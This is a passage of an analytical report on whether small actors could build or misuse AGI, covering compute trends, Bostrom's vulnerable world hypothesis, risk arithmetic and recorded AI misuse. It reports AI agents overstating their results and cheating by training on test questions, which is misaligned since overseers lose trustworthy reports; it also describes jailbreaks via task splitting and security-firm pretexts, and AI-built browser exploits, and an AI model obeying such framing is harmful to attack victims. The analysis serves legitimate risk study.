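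Small builders therefore gain less from each new algorithm, and they may overlook a good one because it looks unremarkable in a small test. The falling training costs described in the previous section come largely from big models, so costs may not fall at the same rate for someone on a hobbyist's budget.

The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, and the study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. In an appendix, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests another possible explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were busy making runs larger. If so, good algorithms for small runs may exist that few people have looked for.

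MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and concludes that the compute needed to match a given level of ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Most estimates are closer to threefold. Even a 16-fold annual fall would help small builders, because a training run that cost $1 billion would cost about $244,000 three years later. But the developers of those later models could learn from stronger ones that already existed. The estimate therefore measures how quickly others can match a known ability, and a small group trying to build the first AGI would have no existing AGI to learn from.

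### Do cheap models catch up in the end?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small budgets will eventually buy nearly the best performance available. They start from a standard formula for how well a language model predicts text:

*L = A·C^(−α) + L₀*

Here *L* is the model's error and *C* is its effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra operations. *L₀* is the error that no amount of compute can remove, *A* is a constant, and *α* is about 0.155. Each doubling of *C* therefore removes only about a tenth of the error above *L₀*.

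They then compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with one who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The second developer pulls ahead at first, but on these figures the gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because the leader has less and less error left to remove.

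But "eventually" could be a long time. In the paper's model, $1,000 initially buys 10²⁰ FLOP. At the combined rate of improvement, the same sum would buy the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of the largest runs in 2025, after about ten years. If only chips improved, it would take about 41 years. The wait for a small builder may fall somewhere between the two, since Gundlach's later experiments with Fogelson indicate that small runs benefit much less from better algorithms than the 2.8-fold rate implies.

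The result also depends on the measure. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the gap closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On many measures without a limit, the leader stays ahead permanently. In their example, one software engineer checks an AI's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, so better models eventually make little difference to her. Another wants the AI to handle longer and longer projects alone, and keeps benefiting from bigger models.

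AGI is a fixed standard, so it is more like the first engineer's goal. If the trends continued for long enough, and if getting better at prediction led to AGI at all, cheap systems would reach it too. They might still lose to larger systems in a war or a contest between hackers, where performance has no upper limit. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson add that their model may fail for systems that learn from their own experience or from synthetic data, because such systems can learn things that human text doesn't contain.

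### Could AI do the research instead?

A small group might not need brilliant researchers of its own if AI could invent the missing method. Kembery calls a version of this the "slipstream effect", in which frontier models keep growing but their discoveries reduce the compute everyone else needs.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested the idea by asking AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they had already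 seen the method.

That is a test of a single method, but other results are similar. The AI company Prime Intellect had several models try to improve a training procedure without internet access. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the most successful techniques all resembled published ones. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of the AI newsletter Import AI, covers a test in which agents post-train other models. The best agent scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for human teams, and some agents cheated by training on the test questions.

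These results may soon be out of date. A leading model had scored only 9.9% in September 2025 on the test that Import AI covered. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Even AI systems that were good at research would cost money to run. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026. Ten people using AI at that rate would spend about $6 million a year, not counting large experiments.

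Better algorithms might also be of little use without more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this by comparing two simple models, in which *C* now stands for capability, *A* for the quality of the algorithms and *T* for training compute. In the usual model, *C = A × T*, so algorithms that are 100 times better make the system 100 times more capable. In the alternative, *C = min(A, T) × T*, so raising *A* above *T* has no effect. A group with 10 units of compute and algorithms of quality 10 would have a capability of 100. If AI raised the quality of its algorithms to 1,000, its capability would still be 100 until it bought more chips. A large developer that already had the chips could use the same discovery at once. The second model is deliberately extreme, but the experiments by Gundlach and Fogelson's team suggest that the benefit of better algorithms does depend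 partly on how much compute a group has.

### Pooling computers over the internet

A group without a data centre could try to combine many smaller sets of chips at different sites. In an ordinary training run, chips constantly exchange updates over very fast connections, and the internet is far too slow for that. Engineers therefore let each site train alone for many steps and then share a compressed version of its changes to the model.

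One of the largest runs of this kind, in early 2026, produced a model with 72 billion parameters, according to Import AI. As a rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token, a word or part of a word, in the training text. With 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, the run would have used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the compute used for Kimi K2.5 and less than a hundredth of that used for the largest runs of 2025.

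Spreading out the work doesn't reduce the total compute needed, so somebody still has to supply the chips. This approach suits an open project with many volunteers better than a terrorist group, which would have to trust every participant to keep the secret. It would matter much more if a new method cut the total compute to what a few dozen partners could provide.

### Signs that the barrier is lower than expected

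Several developments would count as evidence that small groups can build AGI themselves:

- A small team trains a model from scratch on less than about 10²⁴ FLOP, without distillation, and it matches frontier models on private tests of long, unsupervised work.
- A new kind of AI learns difficult skills from about as much experience as a person needs.
- AI agents repeatedly invent training methods as good as the best human ones for a few thousand dollars, and those methods work in small runs.
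- Training runs over the internet grow faster than frontier runs for several years, so that the hundredfold gap closes.

Progress with LLMs would probably show up in such measurements before a small group reached AGI. Byrnes's shortcut might not, since he expects the new method to look unimportant until at most two years before it produces ASI. The absence of these signs is therefore decent evidence against cheap AGI from today's methods, but only weak evidence against cheap brain-like AGI.

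## Do more capable actors mean more deliberate catastrophes?

If AGI reaches many small actors, most likely because they copied it, almost none of them would want to kill millions of people. Still, the more people who are able to, the more likely it is that one of them will try. This argument is sound, but how much danger it implies depends on numbers that nobody has measured and on whether AGI would supply everything that a would-be attacker now lacks.

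### Bostrom's urn

The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom credits luck, rather than careful policy, for the fact that nobody has drawn one yet.

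Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb turned out to need plutonium or enriched uranium, but Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because persuading other physicists to stay quiet would have meant explaining the danger to them. If a government had closed every physics department, the dismissed students would have tried to work out why. Glass, metal and batteries were already everywhere, so sooner or later extortionists, nihilists and curious people would have started destroying cities. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, the survivors live under constant police surveillance, without glass or electricity.

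The vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

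- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** Countries have no dependable way to solve shared problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

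Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A later section covers his remedy, which involves far more surveillance.

Bostrom describes several ways for a world to be vulnerable, and two of them match the two worlds compared here. In a type-1 vulnerability, a weapon is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Easy nukes are type-1, and the fear is that AGI would be too in a wide-access world. In a type-2a vulnerability, only a few powerful actors can cause the catastrophe, but they have strong incentives to do it. His example is a Cold War in which each side could have destroyed the other's missiles by striking first, so ordinary leaders might have attacked out of fear that the enemy was about to. A state-only world would protect people from type-1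 vulnerabilities but not from type-2a.

A type-1 weapon doesn't have to be both very easy and very destructive. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year. Most cities would probably survive that, although a rich terrorist group would become much more dangerous. If the same five people could instead make something that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. A weapon that destroys only one city could also devastate civilisation if it were easy enough, because hundreds of people might each use one independently.

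### The arithmetic

Suppose that *N* actors can each cause a catastrophe, and that each has the same chance *p* of doing so in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that one of them holds back is *1 − p*, so the chance that they all do is *(1 − p)^N*. The chance of at least one attack is therefore

*1 − (1 − p)^N*

The table applies this to three invented cases:

| Who could attack | *N* | *p* per year | Risk in 1 year | In 10 years | In 50 years |
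|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine states | 9 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 36% |
| A million small actors | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |
| Two rival powers tempted to strike first | 2 | 5% | 9.8% | 64% | 99% |

Each of the million small actors in the second row is ten thousand times less likely to attack than each of the nine states, but together they are about ten times as dangerous as the states. To reduce their combined risk to that of the nine states, each small actor's yearly chance of attacking would have to be roughly one in 110 million. The third row is a type-2a vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors are under pressure to attack, and it carries as much risk as the million small actors. Limiting AGI to a few actors therefore helps only if they aren't under much pressure to attack with it.

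The value of *p* for small actors is a guess. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. If one person in a million did, and each of them acted once in ten years, the average rate would be about the one in ten million per year in the table. But Bostrom offers no data for his one in a million, and the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower.

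The figure for states is no more certain. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom cites a study of near misses that puts the chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war below 50%, which implies a risk of more than 1.5% a year for the two superpowers together. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the risk was always very low.

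Nine may also be too low a count, because a government is many people. Bostrom notes that American commanders apparently had delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons for much of the Cold War, and that during the Soviet coup of August 1991 the plotters at one point held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases. An AGI held only by governments could still have thousands of users.

### When attacks are not independent

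The formula assumes that one actor's decision has no effect on another's. In practice, a first attack would probably inspire others by showing that it could be done, though imitation would not change the odds of the first. States also influence each other, since a war draws in several at once. If the nine states in the table always acted together, the yearly risk would be 0.1% instead of 0.9%, but any attack would involve all nine.

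Defences also affect many attackers at once. A security update that fixes a flaw in widely used software protects against every attacker who relied on that flaw, whether there are ten or a million.

The near-certainties in the last column of the table also depend on treating *p* as known. Suppose there is an even chance that *p* is one in five million and an even chance that it is practically zero, because the weapon is beyond the abilities of any small actor. The average is still one in ten million, and the risk in the first year hardly changes, at 9.1%. But the risk over fifty years falls from 99% to 50%. A few decades without an attack would then be decent evidence that *p* is practically zero.

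The same formula applies to the decision that creates the million actors. If many developers can each publish a dangerous model, the chance that at least one will do so rises with their number, even if most think it unwise. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of a research group that releases a biological AI system to speed up medicine, and points out that the least cautious group may decide the outcome for everyone. The group in that example means no harm, but its release could still give people who do mean harm the tools to cause it.

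### Most attacks are small

*N* and *p* determine how often attacks happen, but not how many people die in them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calculates expected harm by multiplying the rate of attempts by the share that succeed and the severity of a success. More actors would raise the rate of attempts, but whether AGI raises the success rate and severity is a separate question.

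*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that deaths from terrorism follow a power law: most attacks kill few people, and a small number kill vastly more. Among chemical and biological attacks, those that kill ten times as many people are about three times rarer. If this pattern held for even the largest attacks, about 14 in a million would kill more than five billion people.

On the same figures, however, the death toll of the worst attack grows roughly with the square of the number of attacks, so ten times as many attacks would typically make the worst one a hundred times as deadly, even if no attacker had become more capable.

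Neither calculation is very reliable for the most extreme attacks, since both extrapolate from a small number of mostly minor ones. There may also be a limit to how deadly an attack can be. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* explains the power law with a simple model in which longer planning can make a plot deadlier, up to a limit that the weapon, the target or the group's resources may set. An AGI that helped small groups exceed that limit would do more damage than one that only increased the number of plots.

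### How long would civilisation last?

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applied the same arithmetic to the survival of whole civilisations. Sotos suspected that civilisations might destroy themselves soon after learning to engineer organisms, which would explain why astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere. In his model, *E* people or organisations have the means to end civilisation, and each has a chance *P* of using them in a given year, on purpose or by mistake. The model assumes that they act independently and that any use ends civilisation. The chance that civilisation survives *y* years is then *(1 − P)^(E·y)*, and the median survival time is about *0.7 / (E × P)* years.

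To gauge *E*, he counted the people who had published scientific articles on genetic techniques. From 2008 to 2015 there were about 1.5 million, of whom almost 180,000 had at least five articles. He then supposed that new discoveries gave 10,000 people the means to end civilisation. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance of using it every year, civilisation's median survival time would be about 700 years, and the risk of its ending would reach 1% within ten years. If all 180,000 people with at least five articles had the means, the median would fall below 40 years. If the number of people with the means grew by 1% a year, a median of 600 years would fall to about 190.

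The result depends almost entirely on its inputs. Sotos defines *E* as the number of people who could make the weapon, deliver it and overcome the defences against it, and someone who has published five genetics papers is far from able to do all that. He sets *E* for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though bomb designs are fairly well known. His count of authors shows how many people might need only one more discovery to have the means, which could be very different from the number who will ever have them.

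Sotos also assumes that *E* and *P* stay constant, although people would surely respond to the danger. He expects new kinds of attack to keep appearing as defenders deal with the old ones. He adds that inventing a defence isn't enough, because it must reach the whole population before an attack takes hold.

He argues that letting *P* vary around its average would only shorten survival. That is right if some people are more dangerous than others. But if nobody knows the true average, the uncertainty makes long survival more likely, as in the earlier example.

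Cooper's 2013 model, which Sotos built on, shows how misleading a single figure can be. Cooper assumed ten billion people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance every year of releasing something that would kill about half the population. Humanity lasted 8,000 years on average before it died out. But ten billion people at that rate would make about a thousand attacks in the first year, so humanity would presumably be a small remnant for most of those 8,000 years.

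### Individuals or governments?

Sotos's model leaves out how hard it is to turn an intention into a weapon. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models that difficulty to find out whether the many people with few resources or the few actors with a lot of power pose the greater biological risk. In the model, an attacker must complete a series of independent steps between intention and release. The chance of completing each step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve, so weak actors usually fail and strong ones usually succeed. The model also assumes that power follows a power-law distribution, with very many weak actors and very few strong ones.

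They found that if an attack happened, it would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Let ten strong actors pass each step 90% of the time and 100,000 weak ones pass it 10% of the time, and suppose that everyone tries once:

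| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, 10 strong actors | Expected successes, 100,000 weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 100 |

Removing a step barely helps the strong actors, who would have passed it anyway, but makes the weak ones ten times as likely to succeed. AGI could also make each step easier without removing any. If it raised the weak actors' chances from 10% to 30% at each of the five steps, their expected successes would rise from 1 to 243. Modest help with every step could therefore matter more than removing one step entirely.

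The example assumes that strong and weak actors are equally willing to try. But a government that could release a biological weapon has to worry about harming its own population and about retaliation, since other states know where to find it. These concerns would lower the strong actors' share of the risk, and the argument for fearing small actors depends heavily on them.

Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits attackers most. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step, finding out how a new organism would spread, is vastly harder than the rest. Spread depends mostly on the world around the organism, so nobody can calculate it from the design. An attacker would have to run slow, expensive tests outside ordinary laboratory conditions, which only a large organisation could do. Montague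 expects that even a superintelligent AI could not help, because the necessary information would not exist until someone had gathered it.

If Montague is right, a million small actors with AGI would add very little to the risk of a global biological catastrophe. In the example above, if AGI made four of the steps trivial but the fifth still stopped all but one in 100,000 weak actors, the expected number of successes would stay at one. But Montague argues from general principles, and has no measurements to support his estimate that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. His estimate also covers only new organisms with global effects, so it doesn't apply to smaller attacks or other weapons.

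### Hanson's missing trend

The economist Robin Hanson replied to a draft of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had seen no data series showing that guns, explosives, germs or computers are making small groups steadily more dangerous, though people often say they are. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Sandberg, who had looked at the theoretical killing power of weapons throughout history and found no strong trend in the damage small actors do; the deadliest weapons need large support teams.

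Kelly's claim is hard to accept literally, since an airline pilot can kill hundreds of people alone. But the pilot uses a machine that thousands of other people designed, built and maintained. A small actor with a copied AGI would be in a similar position. One of Hanson's readers made much the same point about nuclear weapons, which are very expensive to build and maintain, though a thief doesn't pay for any of that.

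*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives a more general reason why a calm past is weak evidence. Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that could cause catastrophic damage. He argues that people rarely discover dangerous weapons by chance, so such recipes could exist even though nobody has stumbled on one. People find these weapons by improving their understanding of nature until they know where to look. Before the physics was clear, the atomic bomb seemed absurd even to Admiral William Leahy, an expert on explosives, who predicted that it would "never go off".

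Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of coated magnesium. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start one that burned everything in its path.

If understanding leads people to dangerous discoveries, AGI could bring those discoveries sooner by speeding up research in general, so their past rate would be a poor guide to the future one. But there may be no recipes for ruin left to find. Nielsen uses the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the view that anyone is extremely unlikely to discover something so destructive and so hard to control. He thinks most people assume this without having thought about it, but he concedes that neither this hypothesis nor its opposite can be tested in the usual way.

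Hanson also objects to basing policy on such arguments. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", and he worries that policy based on unlikely extremes will go wrong in the same way. Some imaginable extreme scenarios call for more government, but in others too much government is itself the disaster, and Bostrom admits that he says almost nothing about the second kind. The objection doesn't change the arithmetic, but it means that a large *N* is not sufficient reason to prefer a state-only world.

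### Do many people want mass death?

Attempts at mass killing with biological weapons are extremely rare. Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* lists only two known cases in which anyone other than a state tried to make and spread airborne biological weapons or anthrax. This may be because very few people want to carry out such attacks, or because those who do lack the ability.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* favours the second explanation and holds that large numbers of people and groups would try if the technology were widely available. The small number of known failed attempts is some evidence against this, but people who expect to fail may never start.

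Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* suggests a reason why better tools might not change much. AI that helps with planning and logistics also makes bombings and cyberattacks easier. Someone who wants to cause harm can already choose these simpler methods, and they would remain simpler. This argument probably holds for most terrorists, who want attention, revenge or political concessions and can get them without killing millions. It is less convincing for the apocalyptic residual, who want everyone dead and have no simple way to achieve that.

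Such people may be rare, but Bostrom estimates that halving this apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill anywhere from a million people to all eight billion, a range of about four powers of ten. The number of attackers needed for a catastrophe is therefore just as uncertain. Halving the number of willing attackers changes it by less than a third of one power of ten, so it makes a difference in only about 8% of cases.

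There are few estimates of the actual risk. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* calculates that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%, depending on how many more people it made capable of starting one. Over ten years, the chance would rise from 1.5% to nearly 10%. An epidemic would not necessarily be a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale, and the uncertainty about attackers' motives also applies to this estimate.

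### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, came closer than any other group to combining apocalyptic motives with serious resources. It had tens of thousands of followers, an estimated $1 billion and a team of specialists including doctors and engineers, according to Bergen (2026) and Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how researchers later interviewed key members, some on death row, to find out what had gone wrong.

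Aum's biological programme, the most extensive discovered outside a state, failed. The cult's chemical attacks killed far fewer people than it hoped. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts three attacks with the nerve agent sarin. In March 1994 the cult tried to kill the leader of a rival sect, but its equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the operators. An attack on the town of Matsumoto in June killed seven people. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen and injuring more than 5,500. Bergen, writing for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, concludes that even terrorists with scientific knowledge and plenty of money had built weapons of mass disruption rather than mass destruction.

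Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the interviews, thought the kind of skill involved was part of the explanation. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports his view that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe. This is the distinction between written and tacit knowledge that came up in the Nth Country Experiment. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of the American and Soviet biological programmes, makes a similar argument in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. She says people overlook the real barriers because they assume that biological weapons are easy to make if anyone can buy the equipment.

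Aum's record supports the sceptics about the 1990s but is much less reassuring about a world with AGI. Bleek found that repeated failure did not discourage the cult. It lacked competence, which AGI might supply. Aum is a single case, so nobody can estimate from it how often a similar group would succeed.

### What would AGI replace?

AGI can by definition do intellectual work, and an attack carried out entirely by computer may require little else. Today's open-weight models can already do part of such an attack cheaply, and an AGI could presumably do all of it. In Sandberg and Nelson's terms, the chain would shrink to roughly one step, wanting the attack done. The argument from numbers therefore applies most directly to hacking. A single intrusion is unlikely to kill millions of people, so the danger would come mainly from very many attacks, or from one that disabled something a whole society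 depends on.

Attacks in the physical world still require hands-on skill. A novice in an improvised laboratory often wouldn't know what had gone wrong, as Second Thoughts explains, because each step involves dozens of small judgements that people learn by doing. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) argues for this reason that a model's test scores matter less than what a person can do with its help. An AGI that could watch the work and correct mistakes might teach some of these skills, as an experienced supervisor does, and automated laboratories could make some of them unnecessary. Neither would overcome Montague's objection if he is right that the missing information has to come from the outside world.

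Teamwork looks easier for an AGI to replace. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that organisation limits what people can attempt, however skilled they are. One person or a group of up to four has to do every job, while a group of twelve to thirty can divide the work among specialists. Copies of an AGI could fill many of those specialist roles, using far fewer chips than it would take to replace a research institute.

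It would also make plots harder to detect. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* models secrecy with the same formula as above, with *p* as the chance that a given member gives the plot away. If that chance is 2% a year, a group of thirty has a 45% chance of exposure each year, compared with 2% for someone working alone. The need for many participants has always made plots easier to expose, and AGI would remove much of that protection.

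The need for training has probably protected people in another way. Until now, anyone who wanted to cause mass death has had to spend years learning how, among teachers and colleagues who might notice something wrong. Few people have had both the patience for this and the wish to kill on that scale. If an AGI supplied the skill, the patience would no longer be necessary, and the rate at which trained scientists have turned to mass murder would be a poor guide to how often other people might.

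As the barrier fell, however, organised groups would become dangerous well before a million individuals did. In Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson complain that AI companies concentrate on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and organised groups. A group like Aum already has money, premises and people willing to do the physical work, so it needs less from an AGI than an individual does. There are few such groups, which keeps *N* small, but their *p* could be far higher than one in ten million.

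## What have small actors done with AI so far?

Small actors have already used AI to extort money, write malicious software and plan attacks, but nobody has documented one using it to kill on a large scale. The AI they used was not AGI, so their record only partly tests the misuse argument, but it gives some idea of which steps toward doing harm have become easier. Hacking has changed the most. The evidence on biology comes mainly from experiments with models that are now out of date.

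### A working exploit for $1,000

When programmers fix a security hole in open-source software, they often publish the repaired code before users receive it in an update. During this interval, known as the patch gap, anyone who reads the repair can try to work out what the hole was and attack people who still have the old version. This used to take a lot of time and expertise, so few attackers could do it.

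Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into exploits by itself. They and their colleagues at Epoch AI gave it up to 48 hours to attack each new version of Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. The model could use only information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

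The model produced a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, even if the visitor clicked nothing. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords and log in to some online services as the victim.

After reading the repairs, GLM-5.3 still had to build a working attack. In one attempt it found a way to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from reaching the file. It diagnosed crashes, abandoned failed approaches and added stages until the attack worked. Its attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second hole that nobody had published. The researchers reported that hole to Mozilla, which makes Firefox and closed it on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder.

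A first attack would cost far more than $1,000. The team spent over $100,000 on its Firefox research, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment for the model to work in. A gang starting from nothing would have to pay some of that, but only once, and anyone who obtained the finished setup could avoid it. The researchers also presumably knew more about directing AI systems than the unsophisticated hacker they set out to imitate.

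The team spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser, but these failed. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a newer open-weight model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

Safeguards did not stop the experiment. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, and none of the companies hosting the model refused. In simulated tests at Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security holes by letting it practise in controlled environments.

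Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports that open-weight models could not do such work before GLM-5.3 came out, and that OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to the models that could. Anthropic had earlier tested AI on 18 Firefox fixes, but only against one browser component in isolation.

### Criminals and spies

The record of real attacks is less complete, and much of it comes from AI companies' reports on customers they caught misusing their products. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report: August 2025* describes a criminal who used the company's coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal then threatened to publish the data, in some cases demanding more than $500,000. The tool helped the criminal break into networks, choose which files to take and decide how much to demand. Anthropic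 concluded that one person had done work that would once have needed a team.

The same report describes someone who sold ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not have written it without AI.

Both were small actors with no known state backing, and AI gave them skills and labour they would otherwise have had to learn or hire. The misuse argument predicts this, but the crimes were familiar and far from catastrophic. Motive was part of the reason, because an extortionist needs victims who can pay, so more skill leads to more thefts rather than more deaths. Anthropic could also close the accounts once it noticed them.

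States have used the same tools. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. It got Claude to cooperate by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and posing as a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made only four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its output.

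Anthropic is the only source for the 80% to 90% figure. If it is roughly right, the campaign is worrying beyond the threat from China, because a criminal gang with an equally good model could probably have tried something similar. The hackers relied mostly on standard tools that anyone can get.

In other state operations, people did most of the important work. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. But they had also set up a front research centre in Latin America and staffed it with local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators' AI-written social media comments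 seem to have attracted little attention.

Reports like these are seriously biased evidence, because a company can see what customers do on its own servers but not what people do with weights they have downloaded. Careful criminals therefore have good reason to use downloaded weights, especially as open-weight models improve, so the public record could become sparser as misuse grows. The record is also very short for the best open-weight models. The weights of GLM-5.3 have been available only since about the end of August 2026, so criminals have had three months to use them and investigators have had even less time to detect misuse.

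### The Binance theft

The FBI blamed a state, North Korea, for the largest recent theft involving AI, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. According to Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and later hijacked an AI tool.

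It is hard to say how much AI mattered to the theft. The hijacked tool was one of the steps Binance described, and without it the attacker might have failed or found another way. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only novelty was the AI tool, which belonged to Binance rather than the attacker, and that none of the other steps needed AI.

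Segal reads the theft as poor evidence that AI gives attackers new skills. It suggests a different danger, that attackers can get in through an organisation's own AI system. Limiting who may build AGI would not remove that danger, because the governments that held it would presumably connect it to valuable systems. A small group might then do great damage by taking over somebody else's AGI for an hour, without possessing a copy. The months of preparation are some reassurance, since few small actors have that much patience and staff, but an AGI might supply both.

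### Terrorists and chatbots

The misuse argument is about people more like terrorists than thieves. Researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague have identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026) analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a part. It opens with the case of a teenager whom police in Montreal arrested in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI's help.

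Some of these plotters were about as small as an actor can be. But the number of plots doesn't measure how much AI helped, and many might have gone just as far without it. Chatbots are now so common that someone planning an attack will probably consult one, as earlier plotters would have used a search engine.

Testimony from fighters is better evidence on this point because they can compare their methods before and after they started using AI. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group that has fought the Nigerian state for years. They said the group had started using AI years ago. According to ICCT's summary of the Cambridge research, militants use chatbots to make their explosives more powerful and improve their tactics, and jihadist groups give their regional affiliates training and guidelines.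 Boko Haram already had weapons, fighters and a war to fight, so AI improved an existing capability. Nobody has estimated how many more people died as a result.

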